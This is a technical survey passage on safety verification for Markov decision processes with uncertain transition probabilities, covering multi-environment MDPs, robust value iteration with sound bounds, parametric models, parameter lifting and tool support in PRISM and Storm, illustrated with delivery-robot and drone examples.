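The simplest safety question is whether the agent can avoid unsafe states with probability 1 in every environment. The answer depends only on the supports of the transition probabilities, not their exact values, because any path to an unsafe state has some positive probability. Chatterjee and colleagues solve the problem by recursion. Whenever the agent sees a transition that is impossible in some environments, it discards those environments. Until that happens, it must avoid every action that could put safety at risk in any remaining environment.

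*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) gives tight complexity bounds for reaching a goal with probability 1, and an algorithm that outperformed methods for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent can't see the state directly. The algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of states and doubles with each added environment, so it is polynomial when the number of environments is fixed. When the number is arbitrary, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Chatterjee and colleagues found that it is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether the agent can bring the success probability as close to 1 as it likes, as in the three-card game, whereas no algorithm can decide this in general for POMDPs.

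Checking a bound such as λ = 0.05 requires the actual probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues showed how to approximate the best worst-case probability to any precision, but their method may need doubly exponential memory. Bordais and Raskin reduced this to exponential memory, and to polynomial memory if the probabilities are written in unary, which makes the input long when they are very small. Their algorithm relies on the fact that, after enough informative transitions, the belief in at least one environment is very likely to be close to zero. It then drops that environment, which changes the result by at most the discarded belief, and repeats until one ordinary MDP is left. Approximating the best worst-case probability is NP-hard even with two environments.

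Two other papers from 2026 consider a fixed number of steps. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, proved that computing the best worst-case reward is PSPACE-complete even if the agent can't see the state. They also found that with n environments, the agent only has to pick one of at most n deterministic policies at random at the start and follow it to the end.

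The problem is still hard when the agent is not allowed to learn. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2026) studies policies that depend only on the current state and the time. Finding a good one is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem whose difficulty lies between NP and PSPACE.

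Researchers disagree about whether multi-environment MDPs are a special kind of POMDP in which the environment is the hidden part of the state. Suilen and colleagues say they are. Chatterjee and colleagues object that a POMDP has no opponent choosing the environment, and that its agent never needs to randomize. Bordais and Raskin's distinction resolves the disagreement. A multi-environment MDP is a POMDP if the environment is drawn from known initial probabilities, but not if the agent must prepare for the worst environment.

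### Which assumption fits the data

If all the data come from one drone with a dented blade, and that drone will fly with the same dent, static uncertainty is the accurate description. There is one true x, and more data will narrow its interval. Assuming dynamic uncertainty still gives a valid bound, because it includes the case where x stays constant.

The dynamic assumption does not loosen the bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state when every state and action has its own interval and the policy depends only on the current state. When probabilities are shared, it can loosen the bound considerably, as in the drone example, which gives 0.81 instead of 0.25. For a list of candidate models, the assumption also removes the benefit of learning, and Brice and colleagues warn that it can be unnecessarily conservative.

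In return, the bound still holds if the probabilities drift within their ranges. An agent that assumes the probabilities are fixed can do very badly when they change. In the card game, nine draws reduce the risk of a wrong answer to 0.14. If someone swaps the deck after the ninth draw, the player is wrong with probability 0.86, which is worse than guessing at random.

Guarantees under dynamic uncertainty cover only changes within the uncertainty set, and data from a changing system can produce a set that is much too small. Suppose x is 0.1 for the first 500 recorded steps and 0.9 for the next 500. The overall frequency of drifts will be about 0.5, and a standard 95% interval, which assumes that x never changed, runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. Even if x can take any value in that interval at each step, the computed accident probability is at most 0.53 · 0.53, or about 0.28. The true probability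 is 0.81 if x falls from 0.9 to 0.1 between the two critical steps. Suilen's method for changing environments discards old observations and widens an interval when new data contradict it, so the set can follow changes in the system.

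## Computing the worst-case probability with robust value iteration

Robust value iteration extends ordinary value iteration by letting nature choose the probabilities that weight the successors' values. For every state s that is not unsafe, the update is

xₙ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · xₙ(s′)

where U(s, a) is the set of distributions nature may choose after action a in state s. Unsafe states keep the value 1, and all other states start at 0. After n rounds, xₙ(s) is the lowest probability of an unsafe outcome within n steps that the agent can guarantee if nature may choose anew at every step. As n grows, the values rise towards the smallest solution of the robust Bellman equation, which is the same formula with x in place of both xₙ₊₁ and xₙ.

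The update requires an uncertainty set that is rectangular per state-action pair, because it picks the worst-case transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, used this update for discounted rewards and for a limited number of steps. *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) extended the version for interval transition probabilities to the probability of reaching a set of states.

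### Nature's choice at one state

The maximum over P is known as the inner problem. Nature can always attain it at a corner of the uncertainty set, but there may be a great many corners. For example, if an action has 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, the set has about 3.9 million corners. For intervals, a program can find the best corner without listing them all. Suilen and colleagues describe the method for an agent that maximises reward. With the order reversed for an agent that minimises risk, it works as follows:

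1. Sort the possible next states by their current value, highest first.
2. Give each next state its lower bound, and subtract the sum of these bounds from 1 to get the remaining probability.
3. Go down the list and raise each probability to its upper bound until nothing remains. The last increase may be a partial one.

This is optimal because nature never gains by moving probability from a next state with a higher value to one with a lower value.

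The delivery robot's intervals were 0.005 to 0.02 for crashing, 0.15 to 0.25 for finishing and 0.73 to 0.845 for driving on. Crashing comes first in the list, with value 1, followed by driving on and then finishing, which has value 0. The lower bounds sum to 0.885, so 0.115 remains. Nature uses 0.015 of it to raise the crash probability to 0.02 and the other 0.10 to raise the probability of driving on to 0.83. The finishing probability stays at 0.15. The update is therefore

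xₙ₊₁ = 0.02 + 0.83 · xₙ

Starting from 0, this gives 0.02, 0.0366, 0.0504, 0.0618 and so on, converging to 0.02/0.17, or about 0.118. In a larger model, the order of the next states can change as their values change, so the program sorts them again in every round.

For an L1 ball of radius d, nature adds d/2 to the probability of the next state with the highest value and takes the same amount from those with the lowest values. In the robot example, this shifts probability from finishing to crashing, which gave the earlier worst case of 0.10. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) shows that the inner problem also takes only polynomial time for polytopes and Euclidean balls. Sets that are rectangular only per state need more complicated updates, because the agent may have to randomise.

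### When the safer estimate has the worse guarantee

Suppose the robot also has a slow driving mode. The engineer estimates that at each step in this mode, the robot crashes with probability 0.003 and finishes with probability 0.10. If these estimates are right, a robot in slow mode eventually crashes with probability 0.003/0.103, or about 0.029, compared with 0.05 in normal mode. Standard value iteration therefore chooses the slow mode.

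But the engineer has recorded far fewer steps in slow mode, so the ranges are wider. The crash probability could be as high as 0.02 and the finishing probability as low as 0.08, which gives a worst case of 0.02/0.10, or 0.20. Robust value iteration chooses the normal mode, whose worst case is 0.118. Both modes have the same worst-case crash probability per step, but the slow robot may spend longer on the road.

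The normal mode isn't necessarily safer. If the estimates are correct, choosing it raises the crash probability from 0.029 to 0.05 in exchange for a lower guaranteed limit on that probability. More data on the slow mode could reverse the choice. For instance, if the data showed a crash probability of at most 0.008 and a finishing probability of at least 0.09, the slow mode's worst case would fall to 0.008/0.098, or about 0.082.

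### Getting a valid upper bound

Like ordinary value iteration, robust value iteration approaches its answer from below, so no number of rounds makes its result a certified upper bound. With a stopping threshold of 0.001, the program stops after 18 rounds at 0.1135. Reporting this number as λ would be wrong, because the worst-case probability is 0.1176.

The error can be much larger than the last change in the values. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) tested model checkers that stop when the values barely change. On an MDP with 41 states and exactly known probabilities, where the correct answer was 0.5, PRISM returned about 0.194 and MRMC returned 0.

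The falling upper sequence mentioned earlier solves this problem. The finished robot keeps the value 0, but the driving robot starts at 1. The same update then gives 0.85, 0.726, 0.622 and so on, and every number in this sequence is an upper bound on the worst-case probability. After 18 rounds the bound is 0.148, so an engineer who only needs λ = 0.15 can stop there. After 38 rounds the two sequences are at 0.1175 and 0.1184, less than 0.001 apart.

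For the robot, the upper value after n iterations equals one minus the worst-case probability of finishing the delivery within n steps. A lower bound on the probability of finishing therefore gives an upper bound on the probability of crashing.

To confirm an upper bound, the engineer can also guess a value for every state, with 1 for unsafe states, and apply one update. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound. The lower sequence starts below the guess and the update preserves this order, so the limit can't be above the guess. For a guess of 0.12, the update gives 0.02 + 0.83 · 0.12 = 0.1196, which confirms the bound. For a guess of 0.115, it gives 0.1155, so the test fails.

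### Loops and lower bounds of zero

The upper sequence sometimes gets stuck above the true value. Suppose the robot starts in a depot, where it can either wait or drive off. A robot that waits forever never crashes, so the lowest crash probability is 0. But in the upper sequence, waiting keeps the depot's previous value, which starts at 1, while driving off gives about 0.118. The depot's upper value therefore settles at about 0.118 and its lower value stays at 0, so the gap never closes.

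An end component is a part of the model in which the agent can stay forever. A program can find end components from the possible transitions, without knowing their probabilities. If the agent is minimising the probability of an unsafe outcome, the program assigns 0 to every state from which the agent can avoid unsafe states with certainty. If the agent is maximising the probability of reaching a goal, staying in an end component doesn't help, so the program merges each end component into a single state and deletes the moves inside it. The two sequences then converge to the same value.

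This works if all distributions in U(s, a) have the same support, so that nature can't change which transitions are possible. Meggendorfer and colleagues call this the constant-support assumption. An interval MDP satisfies it if every possible transition has a lower bound above zero.

Otherwise, the upper sequence can stay above the worst-case probability. Suppose the robot has to wait at a gate that opens at each step with a probability between 0 and 0.99, and the road behind the gate has a known crash probability of 0.5. The worst-case crash probability is 0.5, because the robot can't crash while the gate is shut. But nature can choose an opening probability of 0 in every round, so the upper sequence stays at its starting value of 1. If the lower bound is 0.01 instead of 0, every round averages in the road's value of 0.5, and the upper sequence falls towards 0.5.

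A lower bound of zero can also change the true worst case. If the robot's finishing probability could be 0, nature could keep the robot on the road until it crashed, and the worst-case crash probability would be 1. A lower bound of zero on the crash probability makes no difference here, because nature sets that probability high anyway.

Some models have no worst choice of transition probabilities. Meggendorfer and colleagues give an example that amounts to a robot that, at each step, crashes with probability p and finishes with probability p². For any p above 0, the robot eventually crashes with probability p/(p + p²) = 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks. But if p is exactly 0, the robot drives forever and never crashes. The crash probability can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1, but no value of p makes it equal to 1.

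### A sound method for large models

One way to solve a robust MDP is to turn it into an ordinary stochastic game in which nature has a separate action for every extreme point of the uncertainty set. This can take exponential space, and it is impossible for a Euclidean ball, which has infinitely many extreme points. Meggendorfer and colleagues' algorithm avoids building the game. It merges the end components, finds starting values that are certainly high enough, and updates the lower and upper sequences by solving the inner problem directly, until the gap between them is small enough. For speed, their program uses optimistic value iteration, which guesses upper values and then checks them.

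The algorithm handles total reward and long-run average reward. The probability of an unsafe outcome is a total reward, with a reward of 1 on first entering an unsafe state and 0 at every other step.

The first experiment compared the new program with an older one that builds the game, using long-run average reward and a grid world called Frozen Lake. On one 10-by-10 version, the older program took 26 seconds and the new one less than a second. On the 15-by-15 version, the older program reached the 15-minute limit without finishing, while the new one took 2 seconds. The new program also solved a 100-by-100 version in 12 seconds. Some of the difference may be due to the implementations, since the older program is written in Python and the new one in Java, and they use different input formats.

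PRISM also uses value iteration for interval models but stops when the values barely change, so comparing it with the sound program gives a better idea of how much time sound stopping adds. On four interval models with between 20,736 and 217,155 states, the sound program took 52 to 88 seconds and PRISM took 25 to 111. The sound program was faster on two models and took about twice as long on the other two, and the answers agreed. With L1 and Euclidean balls, the sound program solved models with over a million states in under a minute.

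Without the constant-support assumption, Meggendorfer and colleagues have no efficient algorithm that is guaranteed to close the gap when the agent minimises total reward, which includes minimising the probability of an unsafe outcome. Their fallback may have to go through every possible support, and the number of these can grow exponentially. They conjecture that a better method exists. For polytopes, the one-update test still confirms valid upper bounds, but a program may not find a bound close to the true worst case.

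### Policy iteration

Policy iteration improves a whole policy at a time. The program computes the worst case for some initial policy, switches to any action that improves on the resulting values, and repeats this until no switch helps. Suppose it starts with the robot's slow mode, whose worst case is 0.20. One step in normal mode followed by a return to slow mode gives 0.02 + 0.83 · 0.20 = 0.186, so the program switches. Normal mode has a worst case of 0.118. One step in slow mode would now give 0.126, so the program stops. If it had stopped earlier, it would still have a valid bound for the last policy it evaluated.

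Evaluating a policy means solving nature's decision problem, and a linear program for that problem may need a variable for each of the exponentially many corners of the set of allowed transition probabilities. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani and colleagues instead fix nature's choices, which leaves an ordinary MDP, and solve it with a much smaller linear program. They then improve nature's choices by sorting, as in value iteration.

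If nature starts with the robot's estimated probabilities, solving the linear program gives the slow mode, with a risk of 0.029. Nature then switches to the worst-case probabilities for both modes, and solving the next linear program gives the normal mode, with a risk of 0.118. Nature cannot improve further, so the procedure ends. Unlike the values in policy iteration, the intermediate values here are too low, so only the final one is a valid bound.

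A single linear program can solve an ordinary MDP, but Suilen and colleagues note that the natural equivalent for robust MDPs is non-convex. Its constraints would have to hold for at least one distribution in each uncertainty set, rather than for all of them.

*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) settled an open question by proving that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for L∞ uncertainty sets and a fixed discount factor. Strongly polynomial means that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the number of states and actions, and does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. In an L∞ set, every probability for a given state and action may differ from its estimate by at most the same amount.

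A 2021 paper claimed a polynomial bound, but Asadi and colleagues point out that its argument relied on a conversion to a game that can have exponentially many actions. Their proof uses a theorem about sums of real numbers. Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger version of this theorem shortly afterwards. The policy iteration result does not directly cover the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, because that probability is not discounted.

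### Requirements about sequences of events

Some safety requirements depend on the order of events. For example, a robot may have to get clearance before entering a loading bay. Engineers can write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". A program translates the formula into an automaton, whose state changes as events occur. The automaton for the loading-bay rule needs three states: "no clearance", "cleared" and "violated".

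The program then combines the model and the automaton into a product, in which each state is a pair of a model state and an automaton state. The transitions keep their probability intervals from the model. The unsafe outcome is now reaching any pair that contains "violated", so robust value iteration works as before. The automaton state also gives the policy the memory it needs, because it records whether the robot has clearance.

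Other requirements, such as a robot returning to its charger again and again, can't fail at any particular moment because they depend on the whole infinite run. For these requirements, some automaton states are marked, and a run meets the requirement if it visits marked states infinitely often. In an ordinary MDP, the program looks for end components that contain a marked state, because an agent that stays in one can visit that state infinitely often with probability 1. The highest probability of meeting the requirement is then the highest probability of reaching such a component, and the lowest risk of failure is one minus this number.

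Bahmani and colleagues proved that this method also works for interval MDPs they call "stable", in which every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, nature can make reaching the charger unlikely but not impossible, so a robot that keeps trying will get there with probability 1. If the interval includes zero, nature can make the charger unreachable, and the problem becomes a game between the robot and nature.

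Lower bounds of zero also restrict which automata a program can use. Many automata for LTL formulas leave some choices to the agent, because an automaton without choices may be exponentially larger. For example, a formula may require that a gate either opens infinitely often or, from some day on, stays shut forever. Every run satisfies this formula, but with some automata the agent must still commit to one of the two cases at some point.

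If the gate opens each day with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, it will open infinitely often with probability 1, so the agent can safely commit to that case. If the lower bound is 0, nature can wait for the agent to commit, then keep the gate shut if the agent committed to infinitely many openings, or open it again if the agent committed to its staying shut. The product would then give a failure risk of 1, even though the requirement can't fail.

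An automaton is "good for MDPs" if the agent can make these choices in any ordinary MDP without lowering the probability of success. It is "good for games" if the agent can also do so against an opponent, knowing only what has happened so far. Bahmani and colleagues proved that good-for-MDPs automata are enough for stable interval MDPs, but that interval MDPs in general need good-for-games automata.

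With a good-for-MDPs automaton and a stable model, a program needs only time polynomial in the sizes of both to find the states where success is certain or impossible. Without stability, the game can be exponentially larger than the model. Bahmani and colleagues also show that the usual shortcut of first finding the states where success is certain, and then maximising the probability of reaching them, can fail. In their example, the maximum probability of reaching those states is 1/3, but another policy guarantees success with probability at least 2/3.

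They tested value iteration and their nature-improvement method on stable models of a drone and a spacecraft. Their version of value iteration multiplies the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 in every round, which forces the upper and lower values to meet. The reported probability of success may be slightly too low but never too high.

The drone models had 787 to 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions, while the spacecraft models had 3,200 to 7,200 states and up to 6 million transitions. Both methods solved them in similar times overall. On a model with 1,600 states, nature improvement reached its final value after about five rounds, but each round took longer than a round of value iteration. A requirement to reach a target, stay there and never enter a deadlock was consistently among the slowest to check.

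Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, since every observed transition has a positive estimated probability. However, this doesn't cover transitions that are possible but missing from the data, such as a crash that did not occur in 100 recorded steps. If the engineer leaves the crash out, the model is stable but wrong, and if the engineer includes it with a lower bound of zero, the model is no longer stable. To get a model that is both stable and correct, the engineer has to know from another source that crashes are possible and that their probability is at least some positive number.

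### Software for interval models

Version 4.11 of PRISM came out on 9 October 2026. In PRISM, a user describes an uncertain transition by writing an interval such as [0.005,0.02] in place of a probability. The manual page *Uncertain Models* explains how to query interval Markov chains and interval MDPs. The query for the lowest worst-case crash probability is

Pminmax=? [ F "crash" ]

Here "min" refers to the agent's policy, "max" refers to nature's choice of probabilities, and F means "eventually". Replacing "max" with "min" gives the best case. For the robot's normal mode, the best-case probability is 0.005/0.255, or about 0.020, compared with 0.118 in the worst case. PRISM also supports LTL formulas and expected rewards for interval models. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extended PRISM to factored robust MDPs, in which the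 state consists of several variables, each with its own transition probabilities.

Storm, another model checker, has supported interval models and robust value iteration since version 1.9.0 in August 2024. Version 1.12.0, in March 2026, added verification of interval Markov chains. Version 1.13.0, in May 2026, added bounded model checking, which limits the number of steps, for both interval chains and interval MDPs. With a limit of n steps, n rounds of robust value iteration give the worst case under dynamic uncertainty, so no stopping criterion is needed.

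For very large models, *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024), a package for the Julia programming language, can run robust value iteration on several processor cores or on a graphics card. It now also supports factored models, can read PRISM files, and can calculate with exact fractions, though not on a graphics card.

Exact fractions remove rounding errors, but not the errors caused by an unsound stopping rule. In 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues criticised PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl for using such a rule on interval models. IMPaCT, a tool that builds interval MDPs from continuous systems, uses interval iteration, which computes lower and upper bounds. With the other two tools, an engineer can raise the computed values slightly and apply the one-update test. The robot's value, for example, fails the test at 0.1135 but passes at 0.12.

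## Models in which several transitions share unknown parameters

For the drone beside the wall, the worst-case accident probability was 0.25 when both steps shared a drift probability, but 0.81 when each step had its own. In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) write that interval models are often too pessimistic because they ignore such dependencies between transitions. In an interval model, a coin's probability of landing heads may depend on what the agent remembers.

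A parametric Markov chain has formulas, usually polynomials, in place of some transition probabilities. The formulas contain parameters, and several transitions may use the same one. Choosing a number for each parameter gives an ordinary Markov chain, provided that every formula evaluates to a number between 0 and 1 and the probabilities leaving each state sum to one. A parametric MDP also has actions. The parameters keep their values throughout a run, so the uncertainty is static, and the model requires no assumption about which values are more likely.

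### A formula for the unsafe-outcome probability

The delivery robot, with its crash probability p and finishing probability q, is a parametric chain. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) describes how a program can solve such chains by state elimination, which uses two operations, one of which removes loops. While driving, the robot returns to the same state with probability 1 − p − q, but it can't do so forever, so the program deletes the loop and divides the other two probabilities by p + q, the probability of leaving. The robot now moves straight to a crash with probability p/(p + q), the same answer as before.

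The other operation bypasses a state. Suppose a robot on an icy road either skids, with probability x, or finishes its delivery. A skidding robot recovers with probability y, which puts it back on the road, and otherwise crashes. To bypass the skidding state, the program adds a direct transition from the road to the crash with probability x(1 − y), and a loop on the road with probability xy. Removing that loop gives a crash probability of

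x(1 − y)/(1 − xy)

The result is always a ratio of polynomials, called the solution function. It covers all parameter values at once, and its derivatives show how strongly an error in each parameter affects the answer. It can fail where a transition's probability is zero. For p = q = 0, the robot's formula gives 0/0, although the correct crash probability is 0 because the robot drives forever.

Solution functions can become very large. If a road has n segments with crash probabilities x₁ to xₙ, the probability of a safe trip is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). Multiplied out, this has 2ⁿ terms, which is over a billion for 30 segments. The factored form is short here, but in general a program has to search for common factors, which is slow. The size also depends on the order in which the program eliminates the states. Jansen and colleagues report that the computation takes time exponential in the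 number of parameters but only polynomial in the number of states. Large models are therefore feasible if they have few parameters. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, a program found a solution function of 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds.

### Two road segments and one parameter

Suppose a robot drives along two road segments, and a convoy divides its time between them. The crash probability is x on the first segment and 0.06 − x on the second, with x between 0.01 and 0.05. The probability of a crash on the trip is

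x + (1 − x)(0.06 − x) = 0.06 − x(0.06 − x)

The probability of a crash on at least one segment is highest at either end of the parameter's range, where it is 0.0595. An interval model would instead allow a crash probability of 0.05 on both segments, which gives 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

Parameter lifting, which Quatmann and colleagues introduced in 2016, gets closer to the true worst case without computing the solution function. It lets the probabilities on the two segments vary independently and computes the worst case of the resulting model. If the result exceeds the required bound, it splits the range of x and tries again on each piece. After a split at 0.03, one of x and 0.06 − x lies between 0.01 and 0.03, and the other lies between 0.03 and 0.05. The worst combination on either piece is therefore 0.03 on one segment and 0.05 on the other, which gives 0.0785. Four equal pieces give 0.069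 and eight give 0.0643. Halving the width of the pieces halves the excess over the true worst case of 0.0595.

If the engineer has to show that the crash probability is at most 0.07, four pieces are enough. A program splits only the pieces that fail the check. It also tests individual values of x, because a single violation shows that the requirement does not hold. If the required limit is exactly 0.0595, the splitting never ends, because the pieces at the two ends of the range always give a bound slightly above it.

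*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of splits by first transforming the model to merge successive transitions that depend on the same parameter. In the example, this would replace the two segments by one with crash probability 0.06 − x(0.06 − x), which ranges from 0.0591 to 0.0595, so the first interval model already gives the exact worst case. In the paper's own example, the true maximum probability is 17.5%, but the interval model gives 29.4% without the transformation. Proving that the probability stays below 20% takes at least six interval models without the transformation and one with it.

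The transformation saved a lot of time on some benchmarks. On one family of models, the program finished within two seconds even with 100 parameters, whereas without the transformation it reached the one-hour limit with only five. On other benchmarks, transforming the model took more time than it saved.

### When parameter lifting is valid

The original method requires each parameter to have its own fixed range, including the end points, and every value in those ranges to give valid probabilities and the same support. Each transition probability must also only rise or only fall as a parameter increases, because the method lets nature choose only between the two ends of each range. The merged road segment violates this condition because its crash probability first falls and then rises.

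Heck and colleagues removed most of these restrictions by computing the full range of each formula and solving an interval Markov chain. Their version accepts any polynomial, ignores parameter values that don't give valid probabilities, and allows transition probabilities to be zero. On models that both methods could handle, it took 1.46 times as long as the original on average. It also works on models that combine continuous and on/off parameters. For a power-management system with 16 on/off parameters and two continuous ones, it proved a bound in 0.62 seconds, while checking all 65,536 configurations separately took 699 seconds.

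In both versions, the worst case of the lifted model is a valid upper bound for every parameter value in the range, but a bound that is too high proves nothing. For a parametric MDP, the lifted model is a game between the agent and nature. Jansen and colleagues recommend lifting when the links between transitions matter little or there are at most about 15 parameters, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Even with one parameter, lifting can be slow. On a model of a self-stabilising computer network, it classified 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of an hour. A general-purpose solver for polynomial constraints classified at least 99% in 15 seconds.

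Splitting also assumes that x stays constant, so the bound of 0.0785 can fail if x changes between the two segments. If x is 0.05 while the robot is on the first segment and 0.01 when it reaches the second, both crash probabilities are 0.05 and the overall probability of a crash is 0.0975. The first bound, 0.0975, still holds because the interval model allows any combination of the two crash probabilities within their intervals.

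### Some value, every value, or one policy for all values

Suppose the crash probability on the two segments must be at most 0.0592. It is 0.0591 for x = 0.03 but 0.0595 for x = 0.01, so only some values of x meet the limit. One such value is enough if the engineer can choose x by directing the convoy, but if x is unknown, a safety guarantee has to cover every value.

Safety in a parametric MDP also depends on whether the agent knows the parameters when it chooses its policy. In the earlier example, where two actions crash with probabilities x and 1 − x, always taking the same action had a worst-case risk of 0.9. A robot that knows x can take the safer action, so its risk is never above 0.5. Showing that a good policy exists for every x therefore doesn't guarantee safety for a robot that can't find out x.

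Preparing a policy for each possible situation can also be impractical. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) constructs what amounts to a row of n such choices, each with its own parameter between 0 and 1. If every parameter is either 0 or 1, exactly one action in each choice is safe, so only one of the 2ⁿ policies makes the safe choice every time. Each policy is the safe one for some setting of the parameters, so the robot would need all of them, which means 1,024 policies for ten choices.

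### How hard these problems are

Junges and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether some choice of parameter values makes the probability of reaching a state at least, or at most, a given threshold. They proved that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root. They proved this even for chains without loops in which every unknown probability is x or 1 − x for some parameter x. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, notes that the result extends to MDPs.

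The proof turns polynomials into Markov chains. A product such as x · y · (1 − x) is the probability of a path with three transitions. A sum of such products, scaled so that the coefficients add up to at most one, is the probability of reaching a state along any of several paths. Writing −x as (1 − x) − 1 and moving the −1 into the threshold removes the minus signs.

A safety guarantee requires showing that no parameter value brings the crash probability up to the threshold, which is just as hard as deciding whether some value does. The same check takes only polynomial time for interval chains, and for parametric chains if the number of parameters is fixed.

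Winkler and colleagues proved that finding one policy for all parameter values is NP-complete even when the number of parameters is fixed, and NP-hard with just one. They considered only policies without memory or randomness, although the best policy may need both, as with other non-rectangular sets.

### Learning shared parameters from data

If several transitions have the same formula, their data can be combined, which is called parameter tying. Suppose 40 road segments all have crash probability x and the engineer has recorded 250 trips on each. The engineer can then compute one narrow interval from all 10,000 trips instead of 40 wide ones. Each interval also gets a larger share of the permitted error δ, because there are fewer intervals to divide it among. But parameter tying doesn't help with formulas that are related but not equal, such as x and 0.06 − x.

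*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) also uses these relations. Suppose the engineer has much more data on the first road segment than on the second. The data confine the first segment's crash probability to between 0.02 and 0.03, and the second's to between 0.005 and 0.08. Used separately, these intervals give an upper bound of 1 − 0.97 · 0.92, or 0.108, on the probability of a crash on either segment. But the two crash probabilities are x and 0.06 − x, so if the first is between 0.02 and 0.03, the second must be between 0.03 and 0.04. This lowers the bound to 1 − 0.97 · 0.96, or 0.069, without any new data on the second segment.

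In general, the method learns an interval from l to u for each distinct formula f and keeps only the parameter values for which f lies in that interval. One of their examples is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known and the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are not. The data from that position therefore give the constraint

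l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u

Data from all positions together restrict θ₁ and θ₂ to a region. If each of the k intervals has confidence 1 − δ/k, this region contains the true parameters with confidence at least 1 − δ.

Finding the best policy for the exact region is NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge the set of models in one of three ways:

- Nature may pick a different point of the region for each state and action. This gives the tightest bounds of the three, but robust value iteration has to solve a linear program for every state and action in every round.
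- The program finds the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region, which takes two linear programs per formula, and then solves an ordinary interval MDP.
- The program finds the range of each parameter and computes the range of each formula from those. This is cheaper if there are many formulas, but it loses relations between parameters. If the data show only that θ₁ and θ₂ average 0.5, each of them can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so their average can too.

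These calculations need linear formulas. If a formula contains a product xy, the program replaces it with a new variable z and adds linear inequalities that xy always satisfies. For example, if x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) can't be negative, so z ≥ bx + ay − ab. The replacement can only enlarge the region, so the bound stays valid.

Schnitzer and colleagues compared the method against interval learning with parameter tying on six benchmarks, each with two to six parameters. They simulated 100,000 runs with randomly chosen actions and used an overall confidence level of 99.9%. Each method computed a lower and an upper bound on the performance of the policy that is best in the true model. The table compares interval learning with the second kind of enlargement, on the largest version of each benchmark that the second kind solved within two hours. It converts success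 probabilities to failure probabilities.

| Benchmark | States | Quantity | Interval learning | With shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 294,458 | Failure probability | 0.08 to 0.372 | 0.15 to 0.246 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | Failure probability | 0.123 to 1 | 0.365 to 0.401 |
| Underwater glider | 4,757 | Expected time to goal | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76 |
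| Customer engagement | 19,994 | Expected cost | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | Expected money | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Two parallel betting games | 21,006 | Expected money | 26.4 to 40.6 | 31.1 to 32.9 |

For the rover, interval learning could not rule out a failure probability of 1, whereas the new method guaranteed a probability of at most 0.401 from the same data. The new method took 2,306 seconds, compared with 2,169 for interval learning. The guarantee improved much less for customer engagement, where the intervals were already fairly tight.

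Letting nature pick a point separately for each state and action improved the aircraft bound only from 0.246 to 0.231 and took five times as long. It did not finish within two hours on any of the rover models. Using only the range of each parameter was less reliable. On the smallest customer-engagement model, it gave an upper bound of 5,422 on the expected cost, compared with 49.3 for interval learning. But on a larger version of the parallel betting games, with 185,209 different formulas, it was the only one of the three methods that finished, and it narrowed the range from 13–110 to 25.4–31.7.

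These benchmarks favour the method because a few parameters govern up to millions of transitions and because the simulated data came from a model with exactly the assumed formulas.

### When the assumed formulas are wrong

The confidence level 1 − δ accounts for the chance of unrepresentative data, but not for mistakes in the formulas. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the method can sometimes reveal such mistakes. If no parameter value satisfies all the constraints, the region is empty. With correct formulas, this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty region is evidence that the formulas are wrong. The engineer can then go back to the separate intervals.

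The formulas can be wrong even when the region is not empty. Suppose the true crash probabilities on the two segments are 0.025 and 0.07, which add up to 0.095 instead of 0.06. The intervals from the data, 0.02 to 0.03 and 0.005 to 0.08, contain both true values but are also consistent with the wrong formulas. The formulas then give the bound of 0.069, although the true overall crash probability is 1 − 0.975 · 0.93, or 0.093. Using the intervals separately would have given a valid bound of 0.108.

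More trips on the second segment would expose the mistake. If they narrowed that segment's interval to 0.06–0.08, no x between 0.02 and 0.03 would fit. The test is therefore weakest when data are scarce, which is also when the bound depends most on the formulas.

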